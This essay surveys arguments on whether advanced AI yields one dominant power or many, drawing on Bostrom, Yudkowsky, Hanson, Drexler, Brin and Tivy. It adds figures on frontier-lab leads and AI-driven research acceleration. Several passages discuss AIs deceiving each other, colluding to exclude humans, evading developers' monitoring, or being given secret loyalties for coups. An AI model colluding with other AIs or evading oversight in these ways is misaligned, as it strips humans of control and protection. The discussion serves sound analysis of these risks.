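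Two competing AIs might prefer an agreement to fighting. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100 to each of them. The stronger one would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average the stronger would end up with 60 and the weaker with 20, so the war would waste 20. Any agreement that gave the stronger between 60 and 80 and the weaker the rest would leave both better off. Humans have the same incentive to settle but still fight wars, partly because neither side can trust the other to keep to a deal. For example, the stronger side could accept 70 and later use it to attack.

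The argument therefore depends on AIs being able to verify each other's commitments. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes Yudkowsky's ideal version, in which the AIs read each other's code, negotiate and adopt a shared goal. It adds that this probably wouldn't go so smoothly, because an AI's values may not be written down as an explicit formula, and an AI might deceive the others about which code it is running.

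Dai gave a partial answer in 2008. The parties could watch the new AI being built and check only that, instead of inspecting each other. This sounds harder now, because developers train neural networks and can't tell a network's goals from its code. A superintelligence might understand networks far better than their developers do, but it might also be better at hiding things in them.

Even with perfect verification, it would be hard to choose how much weight the merged AI should give each original AI's goal. Suppose it weights two goals equally, and each unit of energy yields two points towards the first goal or one point towards the second. It would spend all its energy on the first. An AI with the second goal that foresaw this would ask for a fixed share of the energy instead, and that arrangement would look more like a treaty than a merger.

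Dai also noticed that consolidation might stop at two powers, the minimum for a multipolar outcome. Minds that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that each had done so. Once only two groups were left, there would be no third party.

### Why having many AIs might not protect people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that it doesn't matter much who builds superintelligence or how many groups do. Developers train an AI without directly choosing its goals, and they argue that a superintelligence made this way would end up wanting strange things that leave no place for people. A second AI made by the same methods would want different strange things. More AIs would mean more competitors for the planet's energy and matter, none with any reason to save some for humans.

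Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that humans couldn't play AIs off against one another. He thought that even twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In his view, they could predict one another well enough to make reliable deals, but humans couldn't take part because they couldn't check a superintelligence's promises.

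The war example suggests that humans would do badly even if they took part in the negotiations. If each party's share depends on what it could win by fighting, the farmers in the valley have no claim to anything, because they would win nothing. A peaceful settlement between the machines might be worse for the farmers than a stalemate, in which each side would at least have to keep watching the other.

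The weak point is the assumption that none of the AIs would care about people. If one of the twenty did, it would bargain for them, and a union of the AIs would have to honour whatever terms it won. It might need only a small share of resources, because keeping eight billion people alive takes a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that current methods can't produce even one AI that cares in the right way. So their conclusion depends much more on their pessimism about training than on how AIs would combine. If each AI had an independent one-in-ten chance of caring about people, we should expect two of the twenty to do so, though AIs made by similar methods might well all fail together.

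Developers might also be able to prevent a union while they still controlled the systems. They could train the AIs differently, restrict what they say to each other and use some of them to catch the others cheating. Twenty AIs would have a harder time conspiring if a single informer could expose the plan. But these measures are for AIs that people can still switch off, and they don't obviously help once the AIs run industries or armies of their own.

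### People who use AI to seize a state

The single power at the top could also be human. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen. Seizing a state has always required help from many people, and those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

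The report describes three ways this could go wrong. A head of state could insist on AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which might later pass it on to the models they help build. Or a few people could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. A military with good reason to be careful might still adopt such systems quickly for fear of falling behind another country.

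Unlike the others, this argument assumes that the AI does as it is told. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares should doubt that assumption. But a comment on the report argues that the dangers from humans and from AI add to each other. People planning a coup would have to trust their AI with enormous power, and they couldn't easily use other humans to supervise it. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, they would have made its takeover much easier.

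A coup captures only one of the world's nearly two hundred states, so it would produce a singleton only if that state already had a decisive lead or later gained one. Even without global dominance, the coup would be bad for the people of that state.

### Why it might last

A singleton might last indefinitely, even though every past empire has fallen. Bostrom suggests that it could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. Most of what ends bad governments today comes from outside. Rivals overtake them, other states invade, their people emigrate, and foreign successes show people at home what they are missing. None of this would happen if nothing existed outside the singleton's control.

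An AI ruler would also lack some of the usual weaknesses of a dictatorship. Human dictators grow old, and their rivals prepare for the succession. An AI needn't age, and it could store many copies of its goals and compare them to catch errors. Its police could be copies of itself, so there would be no human guards for opponents to win over. These advantages would protect it quite well against human revolt but less well against its own mistakes, because copies of one mind share its blind spots. A flaw could spread everywhere at once with nobody outside the system to notice it.

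Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend has been uneven, though. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mostly because empires broke up. He also said that cryptography could work against some kinds of singleton because it makes central control harder.

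### Why some people would welcome it

Some people who expect a singleton do not fear it. Independent powers can get stuck in an arms race that none of them wants, because each is afraid to stop first. A singleton could end the race by enforcing a limit on all of them. Bostrom also says it could prevent a scramble to colonise space, which Hanson's model predicts would use up much of what the colonists were competing for. It could also stop competition from slowly favouring whatever reproduces fastest over whatever makes life worth living. In the river basin, an AI-run industrial zone that feared a rival might think it had to cover the farmers' fields with solar panels. A single power above both could forbid this.

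He is equally clear that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, whereas if one state among many goes bad, the others survive. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this risk. That would suit the farmers, but they would be relying on the singleton to be good.

*New 80k problem profile*, which introduces an article on power concentration for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions two arguments that some people make for dictatorship. One is that concentrated power may be the only way to stop an AI takeover. The other is that any dictator with enough time to reflect would end up pursuing the good. History offers little support for the second argument, although no past dictator had a superintelligence to consult. The reply is that a single dictator might be eccentric or never reflect, and most of the value of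 the future could then be lost.

A more popular version puts democracies in charge. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AGI first. Supporters of such a project think a race is inevitable, and that a coalition of democracies could use its lead to protect itself from authoritarian rivals.

Rivals would presumably see a takeover coming. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that if one AI seems likely to take over the world, others have a reason to attack before it is ready. Being seen to build a sudden lead therefore becomes more dangerous as the case that one is possible becomes more convincing. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be damaging where opponents were still strong. He also suggested that support for a singleton could build gradually, perhaps after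 a catastrophe, as it did for the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. Powers that had helped design a singleton would not need to attack it first, but the strongest would have to accept it while they still thought they might dominate on their own.

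## The case that many systems would persist

To rule indefinitely, a singleton would have to get far enough ahead of everyone else and then stay unified. People who expect many systems to last doubt one of these steps. Their reasons differ, and several imply that many systems would last without implying that humans would survive.

### Discoveries that leak

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008, argues from how economies have grown that most innovation consists of many small improvements that people make in different places, few of which are worth much without the rest. A firm that finds something useful usually sells it, or loses it to competitors who hire its staff and take its products apart, so everyone else gets richer along with the firm.

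This effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that nineteen firms each make one unit of improvement a year and a twentieth, the leader, makes three. If no discoveries leak, the leader advances three times as fast as the others. If 80 per cent of every discovery reaches every other firm, the leader gains 18.2 units a year and each of the others gains 17.8, so the leader advances only about 2 per cent faster.

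Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart tried to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to Good's idea, except that people still did the thinking. In 1968 he demonstrated linked documents and shared on-screen editing, decades before most people had them. But his team didn't get further and further ahead of everyone else, as its members left for other laboratories and other companies made the money.

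The same sums also show that the argument would fail if too little leaked to rivals. Suppose the leader's AI takes over its research and makes 200 units a year, while the others still make one each. With 80 per cent leakage the leader is only 23 per cent faster than they are, but with 10 per cent leakage it is about nine times as fast. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends less on how clever the leading AI is than on how well its owner keeps secrets. It also depends on whether a discovery reaches rivals before the leader has made full use of it.

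Another reason Hanson expected many sources of progress is that he thinks intelligence is mostly a huge stock of particular knowledge, and only to a small extent a matter of deep principles. One team might stumble on a principle, but it could hardly gather all the knowledge by itself. Yudkowsky saw evidence against this in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind that started with only the rules of Go and within days surpassed the version that had beaten a champion. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow game. Language models offer some support for both views. They needed an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect, but a single company can now hold in one model much of the knowledge that used to be spread across an economy.

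He also doubted that intelligence would improve itself as quickly as Vinge supposed. In 1998 he pointed out that people make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen throughout the century and engineers had far better tools, yet neither had made progress accelerate, because the problems had become harder too. This is decent evidence about tools that leave the thinking to people, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that do the research themselves.

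Hanson's fullest picture of a plural future is his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, scanners copy particular people's brains into software, and the copies, called ems, do nearly all the work in an economy that doubles every month or so. Most ems descend from a few hundred humans. Copies of the same person form a clan and trust one another, much like Dai's loyal copies, but the clans compete and trade with each other, so trust within clans doesn't produce a single ruler.

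Ordinary humans are bystanders in this world, living outside the em cities on whatever property they managed to keep. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it could experience two thousand years in that time.

### High capability without a ruler

Hanson's ems want things and pursue them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether highly capable AI needs to be like that. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task with limited resources and time, then delivers a result. A translation service, for example, translates the document it receives but doesn't try to produce as many translations as possible.

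Services can also design new services. Some could propose designs, others train them, and others test the results. AI research might then become almost fully automatic and extremely fast, which would amount to an intelligence explosion without any one system redesigning itself. Together, the services would be general, because they could quickly produce a new service with any ability they lacked.

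To plan a dam in the river basin, for example, one service might survey the valley, several might offer competing designs, and others might look for flaws in them. A person or a council would then choose. None of the services would have a goal of getting the dam built or stopping it.

Drexler's many services differ from a society of rival agents, where peace depends on a balance between parties with their own aims. The services serve the aims of the people who use them, so peace doesn't require a balance among the services. Drexler also thinks people could prevent services from conspiring, partly by showing each only its part of the job and not letting any of them carry memories from one task to the next.

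But having many AIs does not ensure that power is spread among many groups. A ministry that controlled a thousand AI services would be very strong, and nothing in Drexler's design stops one ministry from owning all of them. He gives a reason to think that no AI will seize the world on its own account, but there is still a danger that a few people will do it with AI's help.

It is also unclear whether people will stick to services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own will outperform those that only advise, partly because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute next. Customers also pay to have whole jobs done for them. So far the market has mostly matched Branwen's prediction, since the leading companies sell general models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But part of Drexler's picture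 still holds, because these agents usually work on a task a customer has set and stop when they finish.

### Rivals with a reason to inform

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that there will be AI agents and wants them to watch one another. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 essay for Wired, he says people tend to imagine AI in one of three forms: the property of a few giant companies and governments, a shapeless thing that spreads everywhere, or a single machine ruler. He compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism, and suggests treating AIs as individuals instead.

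Each AI would have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so it could build a reputation and would have something to lose. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with unregistered AIs, and an AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn a reward. Brin compares this to hiring a clever lawyer when attacked by another clever lawyer. The client doesn't need to know as much law as either of them.

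A plot among many AIs could be hard to keep secret even if each AI was unlikely to inform. If twenty AIs were plotting together and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of informing, the plot would have about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. If each had a 20 per cent chance, that would fall to about 1 per cent. These figures depend on the AIs deciding independently. If the twenty were copies of one model, they might all make the same choice, and a 5 per cent chance of informing would then leave the plot with a 95 per cent chance of staying secret. Brin's scheme therefore needs many AIs that differ from one another. Researchers have begun to test how groups of AI agents behave when one of them cheats.

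The comparison with lawyers leaves out the judge, who knows the law about as well as the lawyers do. In a dispute between two superintelligences, a human court might have to choose between two accounts that it couldn't follow. It could ask a third AI, but then it would have to trust that one. People do rely on experts they can't check, and it's sensible to ask several who have no reason to agree. This works less well when the experts have more to gain from one another than from the person asking.

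More broadly, Brin told Vinge in 1998 that science, courts, democracy and markets have all worked by letting people hold each other to account. That describes well how some societies have restrained powerful people, but those people had roughly the same abilities as everyone else and needed everyone else's work.

### Rules without shared aims

Registered identities would do little unless most traders refused to deal with unregistered AIs. A world government could force them to refuse, but a convention might also be enough. Joel Leibo, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, and colleagues describe society in roughly these terms in a 2025 paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*.

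They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that reasonable people would end up with the same ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They think lasting disagreement is normal. Societies manage it through conventions about what is appropriate in a given setting, which persist because people expect others to follow them and disapprove of those who don't. These conventions hold groups together while letting them keep their differences. They would like developers to build AI for such a society by fitting its behaviour to the setting, letting communities adjust it, continuing to revise it, and dividing its governance among many overlapping centres.

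The paper is about AI in today's institutions and doesn't forecast a world after superintelligence, but it bears on Dai's suggestion that AIs would merge their goals to cooperate. A convention requires much less than a merger, because the parties have to agree only on a rule and can keep their own goals. The farmers might regard the river as sacred while the industrial zone uses it as coolant, and both could still follow a rule on how much water anyone takes in August.

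A convention restrains a powerful member only if that member would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The farmers couldn't inflict such a loss on the industrial zone by disapproving of it. Other strong systems could, for example by refusing to trade with the zone, but they would need a reason to make the effort. Leibo and his colleagues start from a society in which people already have some standing, so they don't have to explain where that standing comes from.

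### Whether abundance ends the struggle

The most hopeful account of plurality is *A World of Views* by Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), two members of the Global Brain Institute, a research group in Brussels. They imagine a society of humans, machines and organisations that contain both, perhaps with some augmented apes and dolphins. People and machines group themselves by worldview, meaning a shared set of beliefs, values and ways of doing things. Worldviews are modular, so a community could copy its neighbours' method of settling disputes without adopting their religion. They are also open, so a community can change its own worldview and live alongside others whose views it rejects.

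In this world, "virtual states" have replaced nation states. Members can join and leave them easily, and most have no territory. People belong to several at once and pay for the projects they want, such as sending astronauts to Mars. Coalitions form to deal with a problem and break up afterwards. The evidence that this could work comes mainly from open-source software. An informal group of eight programmers started the Apache web server in 1995, and by 2013 it ran about half of the world's internet servers.

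Veitas and Weinbaum expect such a world to last by analogy with evolution. Life makes a vast number of small experiments, and the successes spread while the failures stay local. A lost ship does better to send out many small boats than to sail in the most likely direction of land, and a civilisation that can't predict its future should likewise try many approaches. Veitas and Weinbaum think that any society that survives accelerating change will become antifragile, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for a system that benefits from shocks.

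This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't show that variety will persist, since a dominant power could prefer its own control to the resilience of the whole. It also offers little comfort to any particular community. Its proponents acknowledge that there are many more extinct species than living ones, and that many experiments may fail. A plural world could flourish for a million years after a given community had failed.

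Veitas and Weinbaum say their rules of governance would only coordinate, and would not be about matters such as "protecting the weak from the powerful". The weak would instead depend on abundance for protection. Veitas and Weinbaum expect technology to make food, energy and physical safety so plentiful that survival is no longer at stake, and people's choices would then be more like choosing a cheese in the supermarket. They compare this to clothing, which became a way of showing taste and status once almost everyone could keep warm. New styles then developed without any pressure to survive.

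Veitas and Weinbaum don't treat abundance as certain. They say it would be enough if aggressive competition no longer made economic or political sense, though people would also have to lose their evolved habits of fear and aggression. Minds that can copy themselves are a problem even for this weaker claim. If digital minds doubled every month, the rate Hanson gives for the em economy, they would use up a thousandfold surplus in ten months and a millionfold surplus in twenty, because ten doublings multiply a population by about a thousand. The surplus would last only if the minds chose not to multiply or something stopped them. Veitas and Weinbaum come close to admitting this when they note that, in biology, variants of a successful form compete with each other for resources even in an otherwise undemanding environment.

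Energy could run short sooner than that. In *Distributing Cognition*, a chapter in the 2015 collection *The End of the Beginning*, Clément Vidal argues that even if the singularity is near, an energy shortage is nearer. Some things can't become abundant at all. Clothing is a slightly awkward example for a theory of peace, because fashion replaced a need that everyone could satisfy with a contest for status that not everyone can win. There is also only one upper valley, and if people in the city downstream began to want houses there for status, cheap food and electricity wouldn't protect the farmers.

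Veitas and Weinbaum say their world needs a common platform, which would carry exchanges between groups and maintain the conditions of abundance. Everyone would have to support the platform, though other cooperation would be voluntary. They reject world government as one more layer of control on a system too complicated to control, yet the platform would have a good deal of power. Whoever ran it could presumably cut off a community's energy, and a platform that could overrule everyone would be a singleton.

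Perhaps nobody would run it, just as nobody runs the internet. But by their own account, the internet began as a network of fairly equal computers and became one where a few companies control most of the traffic. In 2014 they hoped that cryptocurrencies and peer-to-peer networks would help reverse this, but the big companies are still there twelve years later.

### One brain made of everybody

In *Return to Eden?* (2013), Francis Heylighen argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and devices, connected through the internet as a "global brain", rather than held in one AI system. He expects that within a few decades it will know whatever people need to solve their problems, be available everywhere, provide almost anything at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. The dangers he sees along the way are failures that spread through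 the network, ideas that act like parasites and make people lose touch with reality, and the loss of human abilities through passive living.

This argument counts against a lone AI taking over the world, but it doesn't clearly support the persistence of many powers. Heylighen defines the global brain as a system in which people are so interdependent that they form "a single superorganism", and his precautions include a "global immune system". A worldwide system that pursued one aim and could suppress threats to itself would look a lot like one of Bostrom's singletons, even if it had no ruler and its parts were spread across the world.

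According to an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the global brain would increase individual freedom. People would have more options than ever, and anyone who didn't want to choose could simply take something near the top of the list. The global brain should also be able to explain its ranking, so that anyone could disagree with it. That might be a pleasant way to live, but people choosing from the list would still have little power over what gets onto it. The account also barely addresses people like the farmers, who might want no connection to the global brain but would still live beside a river it managed.

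*Dialogue 11.1*, in the 2015 collection, opens with an objection to this whole line of thought. The critic, apparently the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who edited the book with Ted Goertzel, congratulates the author on making a benevolent global brain plausible but finds no strong argument that it is likely. He says individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant "before such a richly flourishing Global Brain emerges". The dialogue's number and position in the book link it to Vidal's chapter, which describes how people hand over memory, navigation and reasoning to machines, but the objection applies just as well to Heylighen.

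It also applies to Veitas and Weinbaum, who use the term intelligence "expansion" to cover both sudden explosions and gradual growth, as if the speed made little difference. But communities need time to borrow from their neighbours and learn to get along with them, which a sudden explosion wouldn't give them. Since 2015, people have handed over more and more of their thinking to connected machines, while a few companies have come to own the most capable of those machines.

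### A ruler divided against itself

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay by the magazine's editor-at-large Wolf Tivy, argues that even if one AI became a "singleton", with no rivals, it would fall apart. Tivy thinks minds and states hold together only while they are struggling against something outside themselves. Bostrom thought the lack of rivals might make a singleton stable.

A large system has to divide its work among parts such as an army, factories and intelligence services, and these will have different day-to-day goals even if they share the same ultimate values. Some questions also can't be settled by thinking. Tivy's example is whether a superintelligence should build its economy on something like industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. To find out, it would have to build both, and each side would then have resources to defend and a reason to undermine the other.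 If the system had no outside enemies, the only threat to each faction would be the other factions.

He adds that a ruler's values would become harder to apply as the ruler succeeded, because a value makes sense in a particular world and a powerful agent changes the world. He thinks this has already happened to the American idea of liberty, which was clear in the eighteenth century and has become ambiguous because of its success. A superintelligence would change the world much faster, and would have to revise its values or apply them to things they no longer fitted.

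Tivy also suspects that no AI design can provably keep its goals and cooperate with copies of itself. Yudkowsky's institute spent years looking for such a design and didn't find one. Tivy links this failure to results by Gödel, Löb and others about what formal systems can't prove about themselves.

Löb's theorem is odd support for his argument, however. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues used it to get two programs to cooperate, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem keeps them from getting stuck waiting for each other. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would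 find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can prove S, and both programs cooperate. These toy programs are very far from two data centres run by a superintelligence, but they show that the theorems don't rule out unity in general.

A ruler doesn't need perfect unity. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but this doesn't imply that a ruler will split into warring factions. Even a civil war among rulers need not free the people they rule. Four men ruled Rome in turn in AD 69, and three of them died violently, but Gaul was still a Roman province at the end of the year.

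Tivy's argument probably works better as a reason to doubt that a machine empire would be permanent. An empire that ran a million times faster than human thought and held together for a thousand years by its own clock would last less than nine hours by ours. It might last far longer in practice, because much of what wears down an empire happens in the physical world and wouldn't speed up as much. Still, "perpetually stable" is a strong claim to make about anything, and Bostrom's list of security technologies mostly deals with rebels, while Tivy is worried about the loyal departments.

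### Many powers, and humans among them

Tivy does not think this plurality would save humans. He writes that "if AGI works, it will cause human extinction", and he expects war, politics and even religion to continue among whatever comes after. His Palladium essay is therefore the clearest case of an argument that many systems would persist without humans living alongside them. The leaks Hanson describes would also help rival firms or clans survive, but would not give unenhanced humans any part in running them.

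In another 1998 response to Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might not want to dominate the areas of life that humans care about. He compared their relationship with humans to that of humans with bacteria. Bacteria are arguably the dominant form of life on Earth, and nothing humans have done has changed that, but they have no say in human decisions, so survival can come without power. Bacteria owe their success to their numbers and to living where humans can't reach them, and the farmers have neither advantage.

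Drexler and Brin come closer to describing a world in which people have power, because in both schemes AI works for humans who could not match it. Drexler's scheme also requires that many people control the services, not just one ministry, and Brin's requires that at least some AIs would rather stay loyal to a human client than to each other. If either condition held, the valley could have capable help in a dispute with the industrial zone. Veitas and Weinbaum, like Leibo and his colleagues, include humans as members of their worlds from the start, but their arguments for plurality give no reason to expect that humans would remain members.

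Plurality can sometimes give a weak group power. Suppose three groups live in the basin, and any coalition with more than half of the total strength can impose its terms. If their shares are 49%, 48% and 3%, any two together hold more than half, so the smallest group is as useful an ally as the others. If the shares are 60%, 37% and 3%, the largest group needs no ally and the smallest has no influence. A community of farmers might therefore do quite well between two evenly matched machine powers, provided that its 3% was real strength that neither could get more easily elsewhere.

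It would also have to hope that the two didn't make a deal at its expense. Siam kept its independence in the nineteenth century partly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France each promised not to send troops into the basin of Siam's main river without the other's consent, though both took territory from its edges. A century earlier, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up Poland, which lay between them.

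## Whether the leading developer could pull decisively ahead

A weak community loses its chance to bargain between strong powers if one of them pulls far enough ahead. How likely that is depends on how big the lead is and how fast everyone is improving.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the second L months behind the first. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

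| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 256 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | 65,536 |

The 3.5-month row comes from a real measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of coding task that a model can finish about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this length has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. According to the same post, though, developers put disproportionate effort into coding. A model that can handle tasks 1.8 times as long is not 1.8 times as strong in a market or a war, so the table is a better guide to how a lead changes than to how much control it would bring.

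Steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower fixed. If the leader goes from 8 to 16 to 32 while the follower goes from 4 to 8 to 16, the leader always has twice as much. When growth accelerates, each doubling takes less time, so the same lag covers more doublings. A three-month lag is a quarter of a doubling when doublings take a year, but three doublings when they take a month. The follower can therefore fall too far behind to catch up without slowing down or making a mistake.

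The lag can also change, growing if the leader has more computers or keeps its discoveries secret, and shrinking if copying is faster than discovering. The case for a decisive lead therefore needs evidence about both numbers.

### The gap in public scores

In November 2026 the leading American companies were close in capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is a little over four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2.

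Four months is a rough estimate. Epoch's 90 per cent ranges for earlier leading models were about three to five points wide, nearly as wide as the gap. Converting points to months also assumes that scores are still rising at the old pace. If they now rise twice as fast, a five-point gap is only about two months.

Chinese developers are further back. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the models anyone can download and run for free trail the best public models by a similar margin. If the length of coding tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.5 months, the leader's models could handle tasks roughly three to six times as long. That is a serious commercial advantage, but it's hard to see how it would let anyone overrule a nuclear-armed state.

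### Who has the computers

The gap in computing capacity is wider than the gap in scores. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among China's largest. They counted its cooling units to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. Combining this with Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

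The fourteen-to-one ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger may overstate the American lead. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's total capacity, and Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that they would have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, and to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

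Those forecasts came before a new American rule restricted such rentals in November, and Chinese chips can't easily replace them. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

The evidence on computers therefore points more towards one dominant country than one dominant company. American computing capacity is split among several rival companies, and the owner of the largest site has neither of the top two models on Epoch's index.

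### Whether progress is speeding up

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

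METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the speed-up. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

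Doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods, so if only methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic staff, asked informally, said about twelve.

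Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. She thinks a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speed-up AI caused. He points out that a company whose researchers suddenly produced more ideas would buy more computers to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stayed the same, but only about 4.2 times as much if it doubled. Once he allows for the extra computers, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

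This disagreement affects whether one developer could dominate. A lead that depends on buying computers can grow only as fast as factories can make them and power stations can run them, and others can see it coming. If AI improves its own software, a developer could pull ahead without visibly expanding its data centers.

METR's result also doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other companies. When METR included all developers' models, the speed-up was only 1.4. Anthropic may be accelerating more than the rest, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The public scores are also evidence against a runaway. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have gained a year's progress on OpenAI. Yet the two were roughly tied in November, so either OpenAI had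 accelerated as well or Anthropic had started well behind.

### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need those figures to estimate next year's doubling time or to tell whether the acceleration is about to run into a shortage of computers for experiments. Without them, they have to take METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion.

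Anthropic said it withheld the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company knows useful things that at least some rivals do not, and secrecy protects part of its lead.

Outsiders can't simply rely on companies' public statements either. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that in August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

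Public scores have a similar weakness, because they cover only the models that companies choose to show. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Suppose two companies each have a public model at 174, but one has an internal model at 188 and the other has one at 176. The public would see a tie, but at 14 points a year, the first company would be more than ten months ahead.

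A developer's internal model matters most for an intelligence explosion because it helps build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could suggest one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration shows clearly only when the unreleased models are included. A tie in public scores is decent evidence that several companies know how to build very good models, but weak evidence that their unreleased models are equally advanced.

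### How followers keep up

Chinese developers have stayed close to the leader with much less computing power of their own. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, attributes this to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation can spare a follower much of the research behind the stronger model, because that model's answers already contain the results.

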